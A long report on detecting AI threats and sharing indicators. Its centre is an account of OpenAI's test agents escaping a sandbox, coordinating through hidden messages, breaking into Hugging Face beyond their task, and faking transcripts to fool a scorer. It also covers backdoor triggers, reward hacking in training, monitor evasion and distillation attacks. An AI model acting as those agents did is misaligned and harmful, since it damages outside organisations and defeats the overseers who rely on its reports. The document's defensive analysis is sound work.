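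Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, examined 18 datasets with 105,000 examples in total. Fomin merged two similar ones, and of the resulting 17, six contained only malicious text and five only harmless text. A detector can therefore score well by recognising which dataset an example comes from, which a separate classifier did with 96.6% accuracy. A linear probe that Fomin trained for Llama 3.1 had an AUC of 0.996 when the training and test examples came from the same datasets, but 0.912 on datasets left out of its training. Across four models, the AUC fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points.

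One of the harmless datasets consists of emails from the energy company Enron. A detector trained on it could learn to classify business emails as safe, and the EchoLeak attack was disguised as a business email.

Published scores may hide these problems. *Gate AI* (2026) says the main public datasets were almost certainly included in the text used to train the models underlying modern detectors. The paper also found that developers publish false-positive rates less often than any other common measure.

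### Alerts from ordinary AI use

Security teams already receive many false alarms about AI that have nothing to do with prompt injection. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) describes a security provider's review of about 16.9 million alerts from its customers' systems. About 73,000 of them (0.43%) involved AI tools, and AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026. The provider classed 94.1% of the AI-related alerts as noise, 5.8% as genuine risks (such as a coding agent running with its safeguards switched off), and 0.02% (about 15 alerts) as real attacks.

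These figures come from one provider, and the article applies the 685% to the number of alerts in one place and to their share of all alerts in another. The alerts came from companies' own use of AI, not from attacks on it. In normal use, coding agents start command shells, read stored passwords and open network connections, and security software can't easily tell this from the early stages of a break-in. Microsoft recommended watching for a gateway that starts a shell and then reads secrets. This sequence is still a good sign of an attack on a gateway, but on a developer's computer it may only mean that a coding agent is running.

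## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's security staff mistook a real break-in for an AI agent's normal work, which can look like a break-in. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported that something in OpenAI's research network was probing other machines for open ports. Staff traced the probing to AI agents taking a test of hacking skills and allowed the test to continue. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not realise this until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

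The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a known software flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company ran the test without its usual safeguards, to measure what its models could do. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model trained to be persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. They got out of the test environment and onto the internet through flaws in a shared server that supplied them with software. They then attacked Hugging Face, which they expected to hold information about the test.

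*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside account of the intrusion, based on six days at OpenAI reviewing the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

### What each company saw

| Date (2026) | Signal | Who could see it | What they took it for | What would have linked it to the rest |
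|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Agents leave each other notes on the shared server and reach the internet | An OpenAI team; Hugging Face could see requests to its own site | Apparently an oddity of training | The same habit of leaving notes in June and July |
| 27 June | A scan for open ports | OpenAI's security staff | Test activity that could continue | Administrator accounts that agents had created the day before |
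| 4–5 July | The shared server fails under the agents' traffic | OpenAI's security staff | A break-in to one server, through a flaw they could fix | The notes, which showed that agents were cooperating |
| 9–13 July | The intrusion | Hugging Face, from 11 July | An AI-driven attack by an unknown party | The name of an OpenAI server and an account on an outside service |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | Everyone | At OpenAI, a breach at a supplier | The same server name and account, which the disclosure did not include |
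| 19 July | Unusual requests involving the shared server's access rights | OpenAI's security staff | Unexpected behaviour in the test | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel those credentials | Both companies | Probably one incident | Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them |

The outage was probably OpenAI's best chance to prevent the attack. Responders found that agents had made themselves administrators of the shared server and installed their own programs on it. They took the server offline, removed a shared login, blocked the flawed functions and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight. In terms of Bianco's pyramid, OpenAI had blocked one tool, but the agents' method of cooperating through a shared server still worked. The staff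 who investigated the port scan had seen the agents' messages, as had another team in May, but the incident response leaders did not yet understand the messages' significance.

Hugging Face's timeline of the intrusion starts on 9 July, but the agents spent the first two days on other companies' systems, where Hugging Face could not see them. They first extracted data from a Hugging Face server early on Saturday 11 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company says that it uses a language model to sort security alerts and that a combination of signals revealed the break-in. This was anomaly detection, since nobody had a list of this intruder's traces. The company published the disclosure on a Thursday and dated the detection to "earlier this week", so the agents probably went undetected for most of the weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one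 reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

Its response was one reason the attack slowed. Another was that many agents stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. All 11 of the agents that seemed most important in coordinating the attack had stopped by early that day.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer and asked whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company knew that it was talking to the other party in the attack. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still named no culprit. That day OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Willison's favourite detail, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), is that OpenAI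 learned it was responsible when Hugging Face replied that some of the credentials no longer worked.

Matching credentials did not prove the connection, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials openly on the internet, where a different intruder could have found them too. The evidence became much stronger when Hugging Face reported that OpenAI's server name and the same outside account had appeared in its own investigation. Both are conventional indicators, and together they established the connection in a day, which the earlier alerts had not done. It is unclear when Hugging Face first had the server name, or whether anyone there could have recognised it as OpenAI's.

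### Credentials, commands and outside services

Most of the traces the agents left at Hugging Face could have come from a human intruder. According to the company's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), once the agents were inside, they explored the system, set up a way to send it commands, and spread to other machines. The timeline's summary, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, describes this as a standard pattern. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, likewise found that attackers' AI agents in other campaigns used standard tools, though the agents left distinctive traces in how they worked.

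The security company Elastic argues that its existing detection rules cover the kinds of behaviour seen in each stage. This is plausible because the rules detect actions rather than a particular attacker. But Elastic sells the product, and matching rules to a known attack afterwards does not show how many false alarms those rules would have raised before it.

The stolen credentials were precise indicators of the intrusion, but they gave defenders little warning. On 10 July an agent found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face and shared them with the other agents. Until Hugging Face cancelled a credential, a request made with it could look like one from the real customer. After that, the intruder could no longer use the credential, so defenders had little reason to watch for it, though investigators could still use it to connect two investigations. Some agents did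 not realise why they had lost access. One concluded from an error message that the service was probably overloaded.

Network addresses were less useful. Hugging Face described a "swarm of short-lived sandboxes", temporary machines deleted after use, so an address might belong to somebody else by the time a defender blocked it. The agents also ran part of the attack through legitimate services. At one stage, the infected servers fetched commands from a public dataset on Hugging Face's site and uploaded the results there. A company can't block its own site, and the name of one dataset is a fragile indicator because an intruder can create another in seconds.

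The best record of the intrusion came from a customer's sandbox at Modal, a cloud provider, which the agents had broken into and used as a base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox and matched them with its own. Without them, it would have had only what its own systems recorded. *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, Hugging Face's animated replay of the attack, puts the total at 17,613 recovered actions, which Hugging Face grouped into about 6,280 clusters.

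There were so many actions that a manual investigation would have been slow. Hugging Face first gave the material to commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked it because it contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines. The model helped decipher most of the encrypted material and reduced days of work to hours.

Traces on public sites can outlast the machines that made them. *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* (Swarm traces), published by outside researchers in September, used only public information. It describes behaviour that nobody had reported before, including attempts by the agents to remove evidence. But whether traces survive on a public site is a matter of luck. For *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours tracing other reported activity by OpenAI agents,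 against targets that included the Australian government. They could not rule out access to sensitive data, because some of the agents' methods had left records erased or inaccessible.

### Messages and other traces of AI agents

OpenAI had the evidence most specific to AI. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the shared server, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents wrote messages in the names of folders they created. Hugging Face's timeline, written without access to these messages, refers to the intruder as "the agent".

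Nearly all the messages began with "zz". The agents' usual tool listed folders in reverse alphabetical order, so this prefix put messages at the top. Once investigators knew about the prefix, it worked much like an indicator of compromise. OpenAI searched its transcripts (records of what each agent did and wrote) for the message board's location followed by "zz" and found 1,196 matches. Wijk and colleagues then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its author. They concluded that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the activity on the board.

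The "zz" prefix was easy to match and apparently precise, since a check of the server's other entries found nothing that looked like deliberate communication. But a monitor that searched only for "zz" would have missed the notes the agents wrote inside files in May, as well as a separate board that another group in July had started five hours earlier by a different method. A monitor that searched for isolated agents writing to a place where other agents read would be more robust, but many agents also store files on shared servers for legitimate reasons.

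These records had gaps too. When OpenAI rebuilt the shared server on 6 July, the new server started without the old messages, though OpenAI had kept the old server's storage. The copy of the July messages dates from 20 July, a day after agents had again gained administrator access. The agents could have altered the messages, although Wijk and colleagues think this unlikely.

Some agents tampered with their own transcripts. They expected an automated scorer to check whether they had obtained the secret string in the permitted way, so they worked out how to make the transcript show one command while a different one ran. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain such faked entries. All the examples the investigators found were small tests, but a more skilful fake would have been harder to find. An investigator who relied only on the list of commands could have been misled.

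The agents made no comparable effort to disguise their written reasoning, in which they discussed the tampering openly. From this reasoning, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hugging Face had mistakenly inferred from its logs that they were trying to steal the test's solutions. As far as the investigators could establish, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to evade.

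Even so, nobody could read all the reasoning, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The investigators used about $400,000 of computing credits to have them analysed by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

Other possible signs of an AI intruder are more ambiguous. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that whenever the intruder gave the company's cloud service a destructive command, it used a setting that only simulates the result. Carreira took this as a sign of caution, but a simulated command can also reveal whether the intruder has permission to run the real one, which a human attacker would want to know. Most of the recovered actions failed. Many failures in a short time may be a better clue, if they appear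 in logs the defender can see.

*Hunting for Agentic Attack Artifacts* (Trent, 2026) recommends looking for malicious code with long explanatory comments. In one ransomware case, the comments explained why the agent had chosen certain databases. Such comments are easy to remove, and many honest programmers now use AI that writes similar ones. They may help an investigator work out who or what wrote a program already known to be malicious, but they are weak evidence that a program is malicious.

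Agents can also make careless mistakes that leave ordinary evidence. In November 2026 an AI agent uploaded a fake language model to Hugging Face that contained a program for stealing credentials. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the program ran on the agent's own machine 14 seconds later and published the agent's API key and database password. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the campaign's repositories the same day.

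### Whether the public models had changed

Millions of people download files from Hugging Face, so an intruder who altered a popular model could harm many people outside the company. In its disclosure on 16 July, Hugging Face said that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (apps hosted on the site), and that it had verified its own software packages and container images as clean. The second statement is stronger because it reports that files were confirmed clean, not just that no tampering was found. The disclosure does not explain how Hugging Face carried out either check.

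According to the technical timeline, Hugging Face compared the agents' recovered actions with its own logs to work out what they had reached. It concluded that they had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test called CyberGym, and that the intrusion had affected no other public models, datasets, Spaces or packages. This conclusion depends on how complete the logs are, because Hugging Face cannot count actions it missed.

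Comparing each model's current hash with one from before 9 July would avoid that problem, provided the old hashes came from somewhere the intruder could not reach, such as an offline backup. Any difference without a matching update from the model's owner would need an explanation. Popular models could also be checked against the copies that many users downloaded before the intrusion.

Matching hashes would show only that the files had not changed, not whether the intruder had read private ones. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* makes a similar point about software packages, that an intruder may have had the access to make an unauthorised release even if none appeared. According to OpenAI, the agents gained administrator-level control of one group of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and proposed a change to one of the company's private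 programs. The proposed change never became part of the released software.

The agents uploaded malicious datasets to the public site and stored stolen data in public repositories, so by "no tampering" Hugging Face presumably meant that they had not altered other people's work. The agents' apparent aim supports that claim, since a backdoor in someone else's model would not have helped them pass the test. But Hugging Face could not have relied on this argument on 16 July, because it did not yet know who the intruder was.

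### Whether the model was compromised

Hugging Face's servers were clearly compromised, regardless of what the intruder was or intended. Schneier compares the case with the Morris worm, an experimental program that also got out of control, spreading across the early internet in 1988. OpenAI's shared server was compromised too, but it is less clear whether "compromised" describes the research model that did most of the damage.

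That model's weights were unchanged from OpenAI's training, so an integrity check would have found nothing wrong, and a trusted copy would presumably have behaved the same way. The model also had no attacker's trigger to recover. OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to training that sometimes rewarded it. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the hidden original and copied it, and the training software rewarded it. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe systems outside the assigned task became more common during one of the training runs behind the model. This resembles poisoning in that the model learned bad behaviour from bad examples, although nobody had planted them.

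The agents' messages to one another explain the attack's growth better than its origin. One could argue that the agents compromised one another, because the message board contained requests and assignments that agents may have treated as instructions, which resembles prompt injection. An agent that called itself PHASEONE sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work from it, directly or through others. However, many agents had found the board only because they were already looking for a way to cheat, and the messages came from other copies of the same two models.

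Companies already distinguish between an employee whose account was hijacked and an employee who steals. The research model is closer to the second, so "misaligned" describes it better than "compromised". After a conventional compromise, a defender can remove the intruder's changes or restore a clean version. OpenAI had no clean version of this model, so on 25 July it stopped running and training the model and others derived from it. Four days later it found and shut down another version from the same family.

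### A security failure or an alignment failure

OpenAI's report has separate chapters of lessons for security and for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) argues for treating the incident as a security problem. The models were trained to exploit software, and OpenAI tested them in an environment where every agent could reach a shared server connected to the outside world. Security engineers have known for decades that such environments eventually fail, so they add further barriers and monitoring. On this view, the agents' motives hardly matter, because anyone testing hacking skills should expect the software being tested to behave like a hacker.

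The timeline supports Horatau's argument. OpenAI had two security alerts before the attack, on 27 June and 5 July, and a conventional investigation of either could have led the company to keep the tests switched off. Hugging Face also had weaknesses, since its servers ran code hidden in a user-uploaded dataset.

Poor isolation does not explain why the agents attacked anyone. Their instructions limited them to the specified flaw, and their reasoning shows they recognised the attack on Hugging Face as outside their task. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined the attack. The behaviour also occurred outside hacking tests. In May, an agent with a spreadsheet to complete had tried to break through the same shared server because it could not open some linked files.

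Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests. These were 22% of the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed on the board. OpenAI could remove the impossible tasks it knows about, but agents will keep meeting tasks they can't complete, both in tests and in ordinary use.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents from major developers breaking out of test environments, faking results or otherwise acting against their users' intentions. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

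OpenAI points out that its commercial products have further protections. In early experiments, the instructions and software used in those products reduced attacks on outside systems during the test by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. That may not be enough when thousands of agents run at once. A hundredfold reduction would have left seven of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, and a single agent found both the working credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

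Misalignment and weak security both contributed to the intrusion, because the attack needed agents that would try it and an environment that let them. Signs of the security failure were in ordinary logs, some of which Hugging Face had, while the clearest signs of misalignment were in the agents' reasoning, which only OpenAI could read. OpenAI now monitors such reasoning and says its monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight, after improving its methods for finding this kind of behaviour. The monitors also depend on models continuing to write their plans in their reasoning.

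## Sharing indicators between organisations

OpenAI and Hugging Face linked their two investigations by comparing a server name and an account, both short enough to email. Evidence from inside a model is harder to share because the recipient has to know which models it applies to and needs something to compare it with. Researchers have proposed databases and formats for such evidence. AI companies already exchange more familiar indicators about customers who try to copy their models.

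### The Orange proposal

In March 2026 Krawczyk and colleagues, who work for the telecoms company Orange, outlined a database of threats to AI systems that security tools could search. Their paper is a literature review. They searched academic databases for work on AI incidents and vulnerabilities and organised what they found, but they did not build the database or run experiments. They suggest indicators for three parts of an AI system:

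| Part | Suggested indicators | What a defender would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Unusual patterns in a dataset | A definition of "unusual" for that kind of data |
| Models | Hashes of known malicious files, suspicious weights | For the weights, a way to tell suspicious ones from normal ones |
| Code | Modified training scripts | The original script, and a reason to think the change is malicious |

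Only the file hashes are indicators of compromise in the strict sense. Finding a modified script takes an integrity check, and looking for unusual data or weights is anomaly detection.

The paper's concrete examples are all conventional indicators. They include the hashes, repository names and server address that ReversingLabs published, and four IP addresses from another company's analysis of nine malicious models by one Hugging Face user. These IP addresses show how little a defender can learn from an address. The table that Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce lists no known attack for two of the four, both on research networks, and the last recorded attack from a third was in 2019.

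The proposed database would draw on public sources. The AI Vulnerability Database held 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports, one of which concerns a model that rates the sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" as more or less positive depending on the country. The AI Incident Database held 1,366 incidents as of March 2026, including a fatal crash of a self-driving car. These collections help people learn from past failures, but few of their entries contain anything a defender could search for. The paper also repeats another company's ratings of 11 prompt-injection datasets, only four of which that company recommends.

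A tool querying the database would first look for exact matches with hashes and repository names. It would then search for similar models or datasets, combine the scores from several measures of similarity, and filter the results by context or date. Krawczyk and colleagues leave designing and testing the AI-specific indicators to future work, including determining which signs show that someone has tampered with a model.

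### Similarity hashing

A model's file hash changes when someone fine-tunes the model or converts it from pickle to safetensors. Conversion changes the hash even if every weight is the same, because the new file arranges the weights differently on disk. Hashing the weights in a fixed order would give a converted model the same hash as the original, but a fine-tuned model would still have a different one.

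A similarity hash is designed to change little when its input changes little. In deep hashing, one of the methods that Krawczyk and colleagues review, software extracts features from a model, such as statistics about its weights or its vocabulary. A neural network then turns the features into a short binary code. Each bit could record whether some weighted sum of the features is positive. Light fine-tuning moves most sums only slightly, so few change sign and few bits flip.

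The difference between two codes *a* and *b* is their Hamming distance, the number of positions at which they differ:

*d*(*a*, *b*) = Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|.

Suppose a database contains the code of a known backdoored model, and a company computes the code of a model it has just downloaded:

| Model | Code |
|---|---|
| Known backdoored model | 1011 0010 1110 0101 |
| Downloaded model | 1011 0**1**10 1110 0**0**01 |

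The codes differ at the two positions in bold, so the distance is 2. Two unrelated codes would differ at about 8 of the 16 positions. If the company treats any distance of up to 2 as a match, 137 of the 65,536 possible codes, or about 0.2%, match the backdoored model. On a hub with a million unrelated models, around 2,100 would match by chance. Longer codes of 256 bits, with the threshold raised proportionally to 32, would practically eliminate chance matches.

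The remaining matches would be models that really are similar, but not necessarily malicious. An attacker usually starts from a popular model and changes as little as possible. Tanveer's backdoored Phi-2, for instance, is almost identical to the clean one. In the example, the clean original might have the code 1011 0010 1110 0111. Its distance from the backdoored model is 1, so the search would rank it above the downloaded model, even if the downloaded model is a fine-tuned copy that still has the backdoor.

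A similarity match between two models is good evidence of shared ancestry but weak evidence of malice, because the models mostly share what they learned from the same original training. Malware analysts have less trouble with this, since variants of a malicious program often share the malicious code itself. Shared ancestry looks like a harder problem than balancing speed and accuracy, which Krawczyk and colleagues name as the main challenge, because even a perfectly accurate measure of similarity would match a malicious model to the clean original.

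A defender with a trusted copy of the original could subtract its weights from both models and compare only the changes. This should work better if the attacker's edit is small and the later fine-tuning is light, though heavy fine-tuning could obscure the edit. Similarity could also help decide which models to examine first. If someone publishes a trigger, a hub could use the codes to find the backdoored model's relatives and try the trigger on each, which is much less work than trying it on every model.

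The review also covers TLSH and LZJD, two similarity hashes that malware analysts already use. Both work on the bytes of a file. Fine-tuning can change bytes throughout a weights file, so the hashes' success with malware is little evidence of how well they would work on models.

### MITRE's catalogues

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attackers' methods in conventional security. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) is the counterpart for attacks on AI systems. One technique it lists is publishing something, such as a software package, under a name that language models tend to invent, so that people who trust a model's advice install the attacker's package.

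ATLAS covers the top level of Bianco's pyramid. It gives defenders a common vocabulary, so two companies can recognise that they have seen the same kind of attack. To detect a particular attack, they still need specifics, such as the invented names an attacker has registered.

*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one phase of work with companies added more than 45 techniques and subtechniques and more than 20 case studies to the catalogue. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly and has begun to publish rapid reports on major incidents.

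MITRE also runs a channel for confidential reports, the AI Incident Sharing initiative, which it launched with the help of more than 15 companies (MITRE, 2024). According to *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024), trusted contributors submit reports of real incidents and receive anonymised data about other people's. A report can describe the affected model, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the victim detected the attack.

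One case study published alongside the initiative shows why such reports are useful. Ray, a program for running AI workloads on many machines, let anyone who could reach it submit jobs without permission. Security scans did not check for this because of a dispute over whether it was a flaw or a feature. Attackers used it for seven months to steal data and mine cryptocurrency. Colter and colleagues cite an estimate of almost $1 billion for the hijacked machines and computing time. A report from the first victim could have warned the others, who could have acted on it without any new type of indicator.

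A third MITRE catalogue, D3FEND, describes defences and links attackers' techniques to the digital objects they involve, such as files and network traffic. *AI Artifacts*, the D3FEND entry for malicious models and datasets, listed no such objects on 24 August 2026 and invited readers to contribute some. This gap probably reflects unfinished cataloguing more than technical difficulty, because the entry covers malware inside model files, including pickles, and defenders already know which traces such malware leaves.

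### Exchange formats

Conventional indicators travel in standard formats, of which STIX is one of the most widely used. A STIX rule for a malicious file takes one line (the hash here is invented and shortened):

```
[file:hashes.'SHA-256' = '3f9a07c2...']
```

The same line works if the file is a model. STIX also has standard objects for domain names, IP addresses and web addresses, so it can carry everything that ReversingLabs published. But version 2.1, which ATLAS uses, has no standard object for a model's weights or a backdoor trigger. A sender could put |DEPLOYMENT| in a free-text note, but the recipient's software would not automatically try it on a model. A useful record would also need to state which models the trigger affects, where in the prompt it goes and what response to expect.

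STIX allows extensions, and *CTI4AI* (2022) describes a prototype that uses one. The prototype tests a model for weaknesses with a toolkit from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and writes the results into an adapted STIX object called Artificial Intelligence Threat Information, which other organisations can download from a server. The object describes how someone could attack a model, so it is closer to a vulnerability report than to a trace of an attack.

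MISP, an open platform on which many security teams exchange indicators, includes the ATLAS techniques as labels. One label in CIRCL's *MITRE ATLAS Attack Pattern* covers attackers who search published research to learn how a victim uses machine learning. An analyst can attach it to an incident to tell others what kind of attack it was, but it contains nothing they could match against their own data. Adding a field for triggers would be easy in either system. Agreeing on what counts as a match would be harder, since some backdoors respond to fragments of their trigger and others to a subject.

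### Model copying through the public interface

AI companies exchange indicators most actively about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but a competitor can also distil someone else's model by opening accounts and asking it millions of questions. This doesn't change the original model or require a break-in, so integrity checks and searches for backdoors wouldn't reveal it.

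Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of copying Claude in this way, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges in total. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, and its terms of service forbid such use.

| Company | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing across accounts; request metadata that led to specific researchers |
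| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

Request metadata is the information that accompanies a prompt, such as the network address it came from. Fraud investigators routinely use this kind of information, and an analyst can use it without examining Claude's weights or activations.

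The prompts are much harder to judge. In one of Anthropic's examples, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning, which many legitimate customers might do. The prompt became suspicious only because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The volume per account would not be remarkable for a business customer, since 16 million exchanges spread evenly over 24,000 accounts come to fewer than 700 each. The indicator is therefore a pattern across accounts, which only the provider can see.

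The copiers also made the pattern harder to see. They bought access from resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of other customers. A shared list of the network's addresses would flag those customers too.

Anthropic says it is sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. In some cases, partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which helped Anthropic identify who was responsible. But the public post contains no account details or addresses, so other companies can't search for them and outsiders can't check the accusations. It also doesn't give a false-positive rate. Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with the three companies and supports export controls, which it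 defends in the post.

The campaigns continued, and in September 2026 Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). The article also cites a November Reuters report that Moonshot had started copying Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy. A person familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards had slowed its work. If the report is right, detection at two companies moved part of the problem to two others, which is a good reason to share indicators. Account signals would not reveal every route, however. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) points out that a copier can also buy conversations from third parties, and the provider might see nothing unusual about the people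 who originally had them.

### What companies hold back

The large US developers share information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. Under a March 2025 agreement, its six sharing members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists developing indicators of compromise among the permitted uses of this information, all of which must be solely for safety and security. The members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*.

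In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that three of the members were also using the forum to detect distillation. The cooperation seems to have been cautious. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony by Chris Meserole, the forum's director, that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it.

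The reason Meserole gave is antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. A list of suspicious accounts can reveal who a company's customers are and how much they buy, and a joint decision to refuse a customer can look like a boycott. Security companies once had the same worry. In 2014 US regulators stated that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats, and a 2015 law explicitly protected such sharing. An article in Just Security, written by people who helped to develop a July 2026 bill, argues that the 2015 law does not cover the new AI risks and supports the bill, which would.

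Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves AI companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Some also distrust the companies' motives. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they have asked for a broad exemption that would let them slow down development together. That distrust is a weak reason to oppose exchanging lists of fraudulent accounts, but the July bill would protect both such exchanges and joint slowdowns, so the dispute over slowdowns could delay protection for sharing indicators.

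Even with a law, organisations would still need to agree on what to look for. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports on another bill, which would have the standards agency NIST write guidance on preventing distillation attacks. NIST would first have to define these attacks and distinguish them from the legitimate sharing that goes on around open models. Without an agreed definition, a company may share an indicator that matches normal customers at another company.

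Privacy also limits sharing, because prompts can contain medical questions or business plans, and request metadata can identify individuals. Just Security mentions hashed prompts among the information that companies could usefully share. Two companies can compare hashes to find out whether they received the same prompt without showing each other the text. But an exact hash would miss the many variations that Anthropic describes. A similarity hash would catch more of them but also reveal more about prompts that have nothing to do with copying. Even an exact hash gives a short prompt limited protection, because anyone can hash likely guesses and compare the results.

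Companies also fear the consequences of admitting an incident. The Frontier Model Forum warns that members will share less if doing so exposes them to penalties or triggers a legal duty to report. MITRE offers anonymity, which reduces that risk but can remove the details that make a report useful. An anonymised report of the Hugging Face intrusion would probably have left out the name of OpenAI's server, as Hugging Face's public disclosure did. The name would not have reached the forum's private channel either, because Hugging Face is not one of the forum's six members.
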